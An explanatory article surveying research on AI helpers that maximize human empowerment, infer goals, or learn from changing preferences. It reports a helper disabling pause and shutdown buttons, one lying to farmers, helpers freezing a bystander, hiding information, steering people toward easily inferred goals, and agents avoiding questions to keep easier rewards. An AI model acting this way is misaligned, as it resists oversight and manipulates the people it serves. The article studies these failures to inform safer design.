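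The example of the house with the locking door suggests otherwise. If the woman's possible goals are the eight rooms, her power in each situation is the same number of bits as her empowerment was. With ξ, η and ρ all at 1 and the helper's discount factor at 0.9, a helper that maximizes L blocks the door unless her chance of entering at each step is below about 1 in 430. With the plain sum of bits, that threshold was 1 in 130. L penalizes low power more steeply, so this helper protects her better from entering by mistake but also obstructs her more if she wants to enter.

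### Promises by the helper

The helper has better incentives when the commitments are its own. Suppose a man wants to get onto his roof, and the helper would in fact hold the ladder. If he isn't sure of that, he stays on the ground, and his capability for that goal is zero. If the helper commits to holding the ladder, he climbs, even though the helper's behaviour is the same. Heitzig and Potham prove a general version for a single, perfectly rational person. When the helper commits to the policy it would have followed anyway, the person can plan at least as well as before, and usually better. The proof doesn't require the helper to know the person's goal.

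*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), which presents an earlier version of the proposal, strengthens this incentive artificially by having the helper assume that people expect the worst from it, within the limits of what it has promised. Under this assumption, which was not chosen for its realism, every promise that rules out a harmful action increases people's power, so the helper has an incentive to make such promises. If the helper has only a few buttons to offer, it should label them with behaviours that together serve as many possible goals as they can, and let the person press one.

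The 2025 paper also reports the pair's only experiment in training a helper on such a measure. In a small grid, a simulated person could not open a locked door. In all five training runs, the helper fetched the key, unlocked the door and stepped out of the way, without knowing that the person wanted to reach a square on the other side. This is encouraging but doesn't distinguish the new measure from simpler ones, since Franzmeyer's assistant had learned to open doors with a much cruder measure. The predictions about menus, confirmations and promises come from calculations on toy examples, and neither paper tests them on people.

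### Failures that Heitzig and Potham expect

The helper may mislead people about one another. Suppose two farmers share a well, and each will save water only if he expects the other to. If each correctly expects the other to waste it, the well runs dry. A helper that falsely tells each farmer that the other is saving water increases the power of both, and the formula does not penalize the lie. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing any gap between what people believe about each other and what the helper believes about them.

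The helper may also gain more power than it gives. If it does research and shares every result, it will understand some results that people can't, and only it can use those. The objective measures only human power, so a growing gap in power between people and the helper doesn't lower the score. They consider it debatable whether that gap matters if people are also gaining power.

A more worrying problem is that the helper may disable buttons that pause or destroy it. Suppose a person has 100 bits of power while the helper is running and 90 while it isn't. A pause button adds 1 bit by giving the person one more yes-or-no choice, but the person loses 10 bits for each step the helper is paused. So the helper leaves the button working only if it expects the person to use it less than about one time in eleven. A button that destroys the helper would make the loss permanent, so the helper disables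 it unless it expects the person to almost never press it.

A safety device should work the opposite way, because people most need to stop a helper when it is wrong about how useful it is. A helper that thinks it adds 50 bits instead of 10 would disable the pause button if it expected the person to use it more than about one time in fifty. Heitzig and Potham leave open whether such behaviour is undesirable, because it occurs only when it increases human power as they measure it. That defence depends on how good the measure and the helper's estimates are.

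They also worry that a helper might learn a convenient but false picture of how people behave, or work from a convenient list of goals, and they call for independent attempts to break the whole scheme. The list of goals is an obvious weak point. If it has a separate entry for each of fifty kinds of tea but only one for seeing one's daughter, a helper scores higher by stocking tea than by making the visit possible. They offer a version that uses the states of the world as the goals, but then the result depends on how finely the helper's model divides the world into states. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, accept that a helper maximizing this kind of power can game the choice of goals, and they do not claim that any of the measures they compare is a safe objective by itself.

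### What happens to bystanders

Heitzig and Potham's P includes everyone whom the helper models. Most experiments with empowerment have included only a helper and the person it serves, so they could not show what happens to anyone else. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner added a bystander in *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025).

Their definition of disempowerment compares two helpers. Let J_B(π) be the bystander's expected empowerment, added up over time with a discount, when the helper follows policy π. A trained helper disempowers the bystander if

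J_B(π) < J_B(π_ref)

where π_ref is a reference policy. In the experiments, the reference was a helper that acts at random. Yang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the damage. If the trained helper chooses actions that help the beneficiary at the bystander's expense more often than the reference does, by a total of η, and each costs the bystander at least δ, then the bystander loses at least ηδ, minus whatever the helper's other behaviour gives back. This is mostly bookkeeping, but it locates the harm in what the helper chooses to do. An environment that merely offers chances to harm the bystander isn't enough.

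A program generated 400 layouts on five-by-five grids, in four groups of 100 that differed in what the helper could do. Each layout had walls, movable boxes, a beneficiary and a bystander. Both simulated people planned a path to a goal and walked there, and neither one's reward depended on the other's. Yang and colleagues trained one helper in each layout to maximize the beneficiary's empowerment over three steps, and another to infer the beneficiary's goal and help achieve it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the helper disempowered the bystander, with standard errors of 2 to 5 percentage points.

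| What the helper can do | Maximizing empowerment | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box, with no body of its own | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

In the first two groups, the difference between the objectives is small enough to be chance. In the other two it is not.

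The jump to 96% happens because people in the grid can't walk through each other, so a moving bystander can block the beneficiary. Freezing the bystander prevents this, which helps a helper whose only objective is to get the beneficiary to a goal. In the layout that Yang and colleagues examined closely, the helper froze the bystander whenever the bystander tried to move near the beneficiary. A wrong guess about the goal can't explain this, because the helper's observations included the beneficiary's goal, according to the appendix.

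The empowerment helper had the same ability but mostly did not use it. Yang and colleagues suspect that the way they computed the score explains this. To estimate the beneficiary's empowerment, the program simulates many short futures in which everyone, including the bystander, moves at random. The helper's score therefore already allows for a bystander who wanders about, so the helper gains less by stopping the real one. They did not test this explanation, but one could do so by replacing the bystander's random steps in the simulations with its real path. If freezing then became common, the low figure of 27% would result from a rough approximation, and a more accurate helper would be more dangerous to bystanders.

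A more capable helper sometimes did less harm. Under the empowerment objective, the rate fell from 56% to 31% when the helper had no body and could move any box. Yang and colleagues think that a helper with more ways to assist the beneficiary is less likely to need one that hurts somebody else. A body is also an obstacle. In one layout, a helper that could only push boxes pushed them toward the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the round. In another, a helper that could also pull boxes sometimes built a narrow gap and stood in it.

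In a layout from the third group, the bystander started shut in a corner behind a box. The beneficiary's goal never appeared in that corner, so the helper had no reason to move the box and left it in place. This counts as disempowerment only because a helper acting at random would sometimes have moved the box. The bystander had no less power than it would have had with a helper that did nothing. The rates in the table therefore mix harm the helper caused with help it failed to give, and a different reference policy would change them.

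### Including the bystander in the objective

Yang and colleagues then trained a helper to maximize joint empowerment, the sum of the beneficiary's and the bystander's. They used 110 further layouts in which both people had to pick up a key before going to the goal. A helper that maximized only the beneficiary's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of these layouts, a much higher share than in the random layouts. Maximizing joint empowerment instead increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest.

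Across the 106 layouts, the bystander collected more reward with the joint helper and the beneficiary collected less, and both changes were statistically significant. Yang and colleagues note that some people might consider this an improvement, since the helper gives up some of one person's success to preserve another's freedom. In the layout they illustrate, both people still did better than with a helper acting at random.

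A plain sum protects the bystander only weakly, because a large enough gain for one person can outweigh any loss to the other. Suppose shutting the bystander in would raise the beneficiary from 2 bits to 6 and lower the bystander from 3 bits to 0. The sum would rise from 5 to 6, so the joint helper would do it. Heitzig and Potham's P, with ξ = 1, would fall from 1.4 to slightly below 0, so their helper would refuse. P also rises with each person's power, so a helper can't increase it by weakening the stronger person unless somebody else gains.

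But a helper that maximized P would often serve its own beneficiary badly. If she already had more power than the people around her, it would spend most of its effort on them. Yang and colleagues tried only the sum, with equal weights, and say there is no agreement on whom a helper should put first. Even the sum requires the helper to know what each bystander can do, which is much harder in a hospital corridor than on a grid with one simulated bystander, where it is manageable.

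## Helpers that infer goals and steer people toward easy ones

A helper that knows what someone wants doesn't have to protect all of their options. If a woman wants to spend her life behind the locking door, the helper can leave it open for her. But people don't often state their goals, so the helper has to guess them, usually from what people do.

The standard method is inverse planning. Ordinary planning starts from a goal and looks for actions that reach it, while inverse planning starts from the actions and asks which goal would best explain them. The calculation uses Bayes' rule:

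P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) · P(goal)

P(goal) is the prior, the probability the helper gave the goal before seeing the person act. P(actions | goal) is the probability that a person with that goal would act this way, and it usually comes from the Boltzmann model. The sign ∝ means the helper rescales the products so they add up to 1. Suppose a man in a kitchen is equally likely to want tea or soup. He reaches for the kettle, which he would do 90% of the time if he wanted tea and 30% of the time if he wanted soup. The products are 0.45 and 0.15, so the helper now puts the chance of tea at 75%. A second action that favours tea as strongly would raise it to 90%.

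*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this kind of inference as part of an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world and both receive the reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state, a_H and a_R are their actions, and θ describes what the human wants. θ is drawn at random before the game starts and stays fixed, and only the human sees it. If the robot watches someone make coffee every morning, it should learn to bring them coffee rather than adopt their desire for coffee as its own.

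Because the human and the robot share a reward, both gain when the human teaches and the robot learns. In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two office items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. But a robot that sees two staples will probably make 90 more, worth 45.9 to her, while a robot that sees one of each can conclude that she values them almost equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. So she should make one of each, giving up 0.02 to show the robot her preferences more clearly.

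For years researchers could solve only tiny assistance games. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained a helper for the building game Minecraft that had to work out which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses a player wanted. With a simulated player, the helper built about 27% of the house and cut the player's building actions from 200 to 158. It also helped real players. When it made the walls too high and the player broke one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

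### Errors that people cannot correct

That correction worked because the player could reach the wall. In the lunar lander paper, Du and colleagues also tested a case in which the person couldn't correct the helper. They surrounded a simulated person on a grid with blocks too heavy for the person to move. Each helper could move the blocks and see the person but not the goal. One helper updated its beliefs about the goal after each of the person's steps and acted on them, while another maximized the person's empowerment. The table gives the share of 100 trials in which the person reached the goal within 1,000 steps.

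| Helper | Person starts in a corner | Person starts in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidate goals including the true one | 100% | 100% |
| Goal inference, two candidate goals, true one missing | 92% | 55% |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 90% | 50% |
| Empowerment | 100% | 100% |

With a short and correct list of goals, inference worked better than empowerment: from the centre, the person needed 2.6 steps on average instead of 4.8. With a long or wrong list, inference failed about half the time from the centre. In the failures, the helper had moved a block onto the true goal, and the person walked up to the block and waited beside it. The helper's belief changes only when the person does something that one goal explains better than another. This person could do nothing more, so the helper never moved the block. If the true goal isn't on the list, its prior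 probability is zero, and no evidence can raise it.

The simulated person couldn't point or shout, so the 50% figure probably overstates the problem for a helper that can listen. But *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) uses a building task to show that people who can act may also be unable to correct a helper. A person and a robot have stacked one block on another. To finish a wide shape, they need two more blocks at the side, and to finish a tall one, they need one at the side and one on top. The person moves first. The robot assumes that someone who wants the tall shape is equally likely to start with either block, so someone who wants the wide shape is twice as likely to start at the side. If the person places a block there, the robot's belief in the wide shape goes from b to 2b/(1 + b).

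At b = 0.2, the belief rises only to 0.33, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person starts on top, the robot infers that she wants the tall shape and adds the side block. If b is below a third, she can't get the wide shape whatever she does.

Lazarski and Fisac propose fixing this by having the robot assume that people choose their moves partly to inform it. Someone who wants the tall shape can start on top without any disadvantage, so a block at the side must mean that the person wants the wide one. In their calculations, this assumption lets a sufficiently reliable person overcome any prior short of certainty. The fix requires a move that distinguishes the goals without putting the person at a disadvantage, and a person who thinks about the robot in the way it expects.

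People who are still learning a task can also mislead a helper. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) simulated a learner in a grid with 25 possible reward functions. After 181 demonstrations, an observer who wrongly assumed that the learner's habits were settled gave the true reward function a probability barely above the initial 4%.

### When a helper gains by changing the goal

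All of these helpers do worse when they guess people's goals wrong. A helper that can change what people want poses a different problem, because it can make its guesses come true.

Suppose half of the people a helper serves want A, which it recognises at once. A quarter want B1 and a quarter want B2, and these two groups behave so similarly that the helper guesses right only half the time. Its success rate is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Now suppose it can turn every B-seeker into an A-seeker, perhaps by praising A and never mentioning the alternatives. Everyone then wants A and gets it, so this beneficiary tampering raises measured success to 1. Measured by the goals people started with, success is only 0.5, because every B-seeker gets A instead.

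The helper could also ask people what they want. The table assumes that only the B-seekers need to be asked, and it subtracts 0.1 for the time and annoyance of each question.

| What the helper does | Score by final goals | Score by original goals | Average uncertainty left about the final goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 bits |
| Asks | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 bits |
| Turns B-seekers into A-seekers | 1 | 0.5 | 0 bits |

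If a share p of people have goals that the helper guesses correctly with probability q, then steering them all to a goal it always recognises raises measured success by p(1 − q). Success judged by their original goals falls by pq. If the helper guessed every goal correctly, steering would not raise measured success in this way.

In a standard assistance game, the helper has no reason to steer people toward easy goals. The reward always uses the θ drawn at random at the start, so the helper does best by asking people what they want. If a woman started out wanting B1, giving her A scores zero, even if she is pleased with it by then.

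Goals that change over time don't create the incentive by themselves either. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) model a person whose preference can differ in every round, with each round's reward depending on the current preference. The whole sequence of preferences is fixed before play, so the assistant can't affect it. Under that assumption, they prove that the person and assistant can learn to collect, in the long run, at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also prove fundamental limits on what anyone can guarantee when preferences may respond to earlier rounds.

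A helper has an incentive to steer people toward easy goals when its actions can change their goals and its score uses the goal as it stands afterward. Steering then raises the score whenever the added success outweighs the penalty for steering. A helper that can also ask people about their goals will still steer them if steering carries a smaller penalty than asking.

A helper can have a similar incentive even when goals are fixed, if it is scored on success at the goal it infers and its inference is faulty. It could block the ways to B1 and B2, watch everyone walk to A, conclude that everyone wanted A, and get a full score. Correct inference prevents this because walking to A is not evidence of wanting A when people have nowhere else to go. If the helper is scored on certainty instead, fixed goals and correct inference ensure that it is rewarded only for real information, though it may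 pester people for more than it needs. If goals can change, it can become just as certain by making everyone want the same thing as by asking them what they want, as the last column of the table shows.

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive people because the score depends on the true goal rather than on feedback. This is correct for their game, where the designers know the house plan and it never changes. Nobody can read a real person's true goal, so the score would have to depend on an estimate of it.

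The protection from a fixed goal also has a loophole, because a fixed goal can depend on what the helper does. Suppose the helper notices that B-seekers who see A first choose it and say they are glad. If its model assumes that people have always known what they want, the goal that best fits their behaviour may be "A if I see it first, otherwise B1". This goal never changes, and the helper can satisfy it completely by showing A first. Designers can't simply rule out such goals, because some real ones have this form. For example, a man may want an operation only if his doctor persuades him that he needs it.

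### Asking, hiding and steering

A clarifying question and successful steering both make the helper more certain of the person's goal, but only steering changes the goal itself. The helper can test for steering before it asks by averaging the beliefs it would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely that answer is. For an honest question, the average equals the helper's current beliefs, which are 50% for A and 25% each for B1 and B2, whereas steering moves the average to A.

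But a helper with a fixed goal may still hide information. Suppose a woman dines out every week, and her assistant doesn't know whether she cares more about quiet or price. Tonight the quiet restaurant has a discount that also makes it the cheaper one. If she knows about the discount, she will go there in either case, and the assistant will learn nothing. If the assistant hides it, her choice will show which she cares about more. She may overpay tonight, but the assistant may be able to help her choose better dinners for many weeks afterward. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) proves that a helper that fully shares a person's goal can have this reason to hide information when the person considers only the immediate result of each choice. The reason disappears if the person can tell the helper her preferences.

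People's goals can also become easier to infer without changing. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two short drives in a simple game they preferred. Showing people the relevant calculations, training them or rewording the question could each bring their answers closer to the model of preferences a learning program used. The game's scoring stayed the same, so people's answers could change without their goals changing. Outside a game, it would be much harder to tell whether such training had changed people's preferences or only how they expressed them.

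### Riggable and influenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) formalizes the test on averages for agents that learn a reward function while acting on it. A learning process is any rule that assigns a probability P(R | h) to each reward function R after a history h of actions and observations.

The process is riggable if the agent's choice of policy can change the reward function it expects to end up with, averaged over everything that might happen, and unriggable otherwise. Turning B-seekers into A-seekers is rigging because it changes that average.

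A stricter condition is that the process be uninfluenceable, which means that the right reward function depends only on facts that the agent can't alter. Formally, there must be a rule P(R | μ) for each possible environment μ such that

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

The agent then learns about its reward only by learning which environment it is in. Any process that does not meet this condition is influenceable. Every riggable process is influenceable, but some influenceable processes are unriggable.

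Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. If the parents always agree, the child's choice of parent can't change the answer, so the process is uninfluenceable. If the mother would certainly say banker and the father doctor, the child can choose the career by choosing whom to ask, which is rigging. If each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other, the chance of banker is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But it is still influenceable, because whenever the parents disagree, the choice of parent determines the career.

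Influence that passes the test on averages can still do harm. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. A reward for white winning and a reward for black winning remain equally likely, but the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

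They also trained agents on a small grid based on the career example. Money and a stethoscope each lay one square from the start. The money was worth 10 to a banker, and the stethoscope was worth 1 to a doctor. The father stood nearer than the mother, and each move carried a penalty of 0.1. An agent that asked nobody stayed half banker and half doctor. The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct and compared a standard agent with one that used their repair.

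| Parents' answers | What the standard agent learned to do | Score as it counts | True score | True score with the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Ask the mother, take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Ask nobody, take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Ask the father and obey | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same, either equally likely | Ask the father and obey | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

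The second row is the most worrying. The agent has in effect learned that both parents would say doctor, but it avoids asking so that it can keep the easier reward. In the first row, it walks to the mother for an answer it could already predict, because it becomes a banker only if it hears her say so. If asking her reduced the reward by an extra 1 for either career, a standard agent would still ask, even though a banker and a doctor would both be worse off. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never makes a choice that is certain to be worse under every reward function it might learn.

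They repair this by making the reward depend on what would have happened under some default policy. For example, an agent told to maximize whatever reward someone writes in an envelope an hour from now can write the reward itself. Tampering with the envelope wouldn't increase its reward if the instruction referred to what someone would have written had the agent stayed switched off. On the grid, the default was to walk to the mother, so the repaired agent pursued whatever she would have said. In the A and B example, the helper could score itself by the goals people would have had if it had kept quiet. Steering would then earn 0.5, so the helper would ask instead.

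The repair depends heavily on the default. If the default had been to walk to the father, his answer would have been correct. The helper also has to predict something that never happens, so nobody can check the prediction directly. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so designers would have to settle a great deal in advance. And a helper that scores itself by what people would have wanted without it gets no credit for changing their minds for the better. This raises the separate question of which of a changing person's preferences should count.

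### The helper's own actions are not evidence

A helper can easily make the mistake of treating its own actions as evidence of a person's goal, which can lead to faulty inference. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes a helper that assumes the person makes a joint plan for both of them and expects the helper to do its part. An outside observer who shares this assumption can learn about the person's goal from what either of them does. The helper's own actions don't give it the same evidence, because they aren't a product of the person's plan.

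Suppose the person wants either a red gem, which she can reach alone, or a blue one, for which the helper must fetch a key. The two are equally likely at first. The helper would stand still 90% of the time under the plan for the red gem and 10% of the time under the plan for the blue one. If it hasn't moved yet and treats its own stillness as evidence of her goal, the probability it assigns to the red gem rises to 90% after one step and almost 99% after two. It concludes that she doesn't need help and keeps standing still, although she has done nothing to suggest which gem she wants.

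Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore treat the helper's actions as interventions, using the do-operator of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. If the person's model of the world and her reliability are the same for every goal, the update is

P(goal | a_H, do(a_R)) ∝ P(goal) · Π P(a_H | s, goal)

The product runs over the person's actions only, so standing still leaves the helper's belief at 50%. The helper's actions do affect the belief through the state s, because the helper judges each of the person's actions in the situation it has created. If it has closed the ways to B1 and B2, her walk to A is about equally likely under every goal and carries almost no information.

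The do-operator removes the false evidence by cutting the link from the person's goal to the helper's action. But if the person's goals can change, the helper still has an incentive to steer them, because the do-operator leaves any link from the helper's action to the person's later goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model has no such link because the person has one goal throughout.

### Evidence from people

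Steering toward easily recognised goals has so far been derived in theory but not observed in people. Armstrong and colleagues' agents did learn to choose or avoid answers for their own benefit, but in a grid whose rules allowed it. No study published up to late 2026 appears to have given a goal-inferring helper the means to change people's goals and tested whether it moved them toward the ones it could infer most easily.

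The closest evidence is on how much chatbots shape what users ask for. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) used language models to break 638 real conversations into small requirements, such as a rest stop after lunch in a travel plan, and to trace where each came from. The chatbots did 11–26% of the goal shaping, depending on the type of task, and influenced specific details most. In simulations, the assistant's share of new requirements rose from 31% to 70% when users gave only vague directions.

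The simulated assistants met 75.1% of the requirements they had introduced and 62.7% of those from users. If those rates stayed the same while the assistants' share of the requirements rose from 31% to 70%, the overall rate would rise from about 66% to 71% without the assistants serving any user's request better. The A and B example works the same way, on a larger scale. But when the assistants introduced requirements, they may simply have been describing what they were about to do. They carried out many of these requirements in the same turn, and the rate for the rest was 61.5%. So the gap doesn't show that assistants choose easy requirements in order to score well.

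*Optimized but Unowned* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 470 people either wrote their own personal goals or received goals written by a language model, with a follow-up two weeks later. The model's goals were better structured but less motivating, and the loss of motivation was greatest among people with little confidence in their own abilities. This suggests that replacing someone's goal can have a downside even when the new goal is better structured, though it isn't an example of steering, since the model wasn't optimized to make people's goals easier to infer.

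## Objectives for people whose preferences can change

A helper that turns B-seekers into A-seekers serves their original goals poorly, and in that example the original goals were clearly the right standard. Often they aren't the right standard, because people outgrow goals, and some of the best things one person does for another, such as teaching, change what the other person wants.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where the right standard is unclear. Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food. If the assistant has learned that soothing her health worries satisfies her more than continuing to urge her to eat well, it will support the fast food. She really will be satisfied, but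 the Alice who gave the first instruction would be horrified.

To study such cases, Carroll and colleagues extend the usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning, which has a single fixed reward function. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, has five parts:

⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of states of the world, and A is the set of actions open to the helper. Θ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. A cognitive state θ covers anything that affects how the person judges the helper's actions, including preferences, beliefs and moods. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a, taken in world state s and cognitive state θ, leads to s′ and θ′, so an action can change both the world and the person's cognitive state. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward that the person, when in θ, assigns to the step from s to s′ under action a. People in one cognitive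 state can also judge steps that would happen while they are in another. For example, someone can leave instructions in case they develop dementia.

A policy is optimal for θ if it gives the highest expected total of R_θ. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal for every θ that the person could reach. Somebody then has to decide which R_θ should count when choosing a policy.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

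Carroll and colleagues' main example is about Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, a system can show him some, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him in his original state or returns him to it. Each version of Bob rates the two actions differently:

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
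| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

Original Bob wants to never see this material, even at times when he would have come to like it, while converted Bob wants to always see it. No policy is best for both, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

One natural objective, real-time reward, scores each step by the preferences the person has at that step. The first push scores −100, because original Bob judges it, and every later push scores +100. Over H steps, pushing scores 100H − 200 and doing nothing scores 10H. Doing nothing scores higher over two steps, 20 to 0, but pushing scores higher over every longer horizon. Over three steps, pushing scores 100 and doing nothing scores 30, even though original Bob would score those three pushes at −300.

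A defender of real-time reward could accept this result and argue that, if the numbers are right, Bob's conversion is an unpleasant start to a life he enjoys more. Carroll and colleagues answer that the sum makes sense only if the two Bobs' ratings are on the same scale, and philosophers dispute whether they are. Original Bob also can't protect himself by reporting a larger penalty, because converted Bob could then report a larger reward, and both could keep raising their numbers forever.

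Scoring every step by the person's initial preferences has the opposite fault. This protects Bob if the system starts with him before he is converted. But if someone else has already converted him, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he recovers his doubts, it will convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob for his preferences again every few months may not help, because once converted he will ask for more conspiracy theories. A therapy chatbot with this objective could likewise encourage unhealthy habits of thought that a client would otherwise have come to question.

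A helper that optimizes for a person's initial preferences can also cause the person to lose those preferences. In one example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but he isn't pursuing it. If the helper motivates him to write, he becomes a poet and finds that he hates the life. By his initial preferences, the helper should keep him working as a poet indefinitely, even though each step is worth −10 by his new preferences.

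### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table shows what an AI should do for Bob and Derek under each one. The horizon is at least three steps for every objective except the myopic one.

| Objective | Preferences that score a step | Original Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Convert | Leave alone |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Convert | Encourage until the last step |
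| Initial reward | Those the person starts with | Leave alone | Encourage |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had by then without the helper | Leave alone | Encourage |
| Myopic reward | Present ones, looking one step ahead | Leave alone | Encourage |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time, but the helper must leave the course of preferences unchanged | Leave alone | Leave alone |
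| ParetoUD | All that the person could reach | Leave alone | Leave alone |

The first six objectives can all lead to influence that the person has good reason to object to. Final reward is the most permissive, because it ignores everything Bob thought before his conversion, and it favours converting him even over a single step. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its finished answers resembles this objective, since the raters judge each answer after it has influenced them. This may help explain why chatbots flatter. With Derek, a final-reward helper keeps him writing and stops just before the end, so that he is still ambitious when he looks back and scores what happened.

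Natural shifts reward doesn't hold people to their earlier preferences, because it follows the changes they would have gone through anyway. But Derek would have stayed ambitious without the helper, so the helper still makes him a poet. Privileged reward works if the designer picks the right preferences, but that requires having already answered the original question. Even then, the helper can push a person away from those preferences, as it does with Derek.

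The last two objectives mostly avoid bad influence by doing very little. Constrained real-time reward forbids any change to how a person's preferences would have developed, so it rules out most teaching and therapy. ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues also propose, permits influence if nobody's judgement is against it. A policy π is unambiguously desirable (the "UD" in the name) if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ

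where EU_θ is the expected total reward by the standards of θ, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Among such policies, the helper must choose one that it can't improve for some θ without making it worse for another. Doing nothing always passes the first test, and for Bob, Derek and many others it is the only policy that does.

Requiring unanimity also protects people less than it seems to. In another of the paper's examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always drinks one less than he aims for. ParetoUD recommends that a helper frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three and drinks two. Charlie's rating of his own day then falls from −1 to −5, mostly because he is now anxious. Each θ has a fixed level of anxiety that affects Charlie's rating of every policy equally, so the anxiety never counts against frightening him. Carroll and colleagues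 mark this outcome as hard to assess, but it looks like a clear failure of the test.

### What a different horizon changes

Shortening the horizon can help prevent bad influence, as with Bob, who is safe at two steps but not at three. A system that looks one step ahead can't learn a manipulation that takes ten, and it has no time to make up the reward it loses at first by influencing someone. Carroll and colleagues prove that if a change in preferences is permanent, and the best average reward after it is higher than the best average without it, real-time reward favours influence once the horizon is long enough.

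But a short horizon also leaves out harm that comes later. Clickbait pleases a reader for a moment and then lowers their opinion of everything the system recommends. A system that optimizes only one step ahead will still recommend it. A longer horizon usually prevents this, which was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

The two effects can combine. In a constructed example, doing nothing gives a reward of 1 per step. Influence gives -10 on each of the first two steps, then 9 on the third, falling by 1 each step after that. Influence is the better choice only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so a designer who tested the system at horizons of 5 and 20 would not see it choose influence.

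### The same numbers at the gym

Diana is lying on the couch, tired. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which gives her energy, or leave her on the couch. While tired, she rates the nudge at −100 and being left on the couch at 10. Once energized, she rates them at 100 and −100.

Diana's numbers are the same as Bob's, and the actions change her state just as they change his. Any formula that uses only the numbers and these state changes must therefore treat the two alike. But many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and would at least consider letting the trainer nudge Diana. If they are right, no such formula is correct for both, and a general-purpose helper will meet people like Bob and people like Diana.

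One objection is that the model is incomplete, because it omits the fact that Bob acquires false beliefs and Diana doesn't. Carroll and colleagues accept that such omissions are part of the problem, but they doubt that designers could collect everything relevant, and think it plausible that a program learning rewards from people would return nearly the same numbers for both cases. They also acknowledge that their model gives people no direct way to rate a change of preferences itself, for example to say "I don't mind changing my mind, but not like that." Their argument therefore shows that ratings of actions alone are not enough to tell a good change from a bad one, but leaves open whether adding facts about the change would be enough.

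### Adaptive preferences and abandoned ambitions

Philosophers were discussing such changes long before recommender systems existed. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (2016, first published in 1983) starts from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, one that has shifted to fit the available options. A utilitarian who counts only satisfied wants would see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, even though he thinks them sour only because he expects not to get them. His opinion can therefore hardly justify keeping them from him. Elster points out that if people's wants adapted to anything at all, every policy would satisfy them and this kind of utilitarianism would give no guidance.

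A helper scored on satisfaction could therefore do well by narrowing someone's options and waiting for their preferences to adapt, without persuading them of anything. Adaptive preferences are also a problem for objectives that compare the helper's actions with doing nothing. If the grapes were out of reach before the helper arrived, the fox's natural preference is to go without, and fetching them would not increase the natural shifts reward.

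Not all such adaptation is bad. A runner who loses the use of her legs and sets out to love swimming has also changed her wants to fit her options, but unlike the fox, she knows what she is doing and why.

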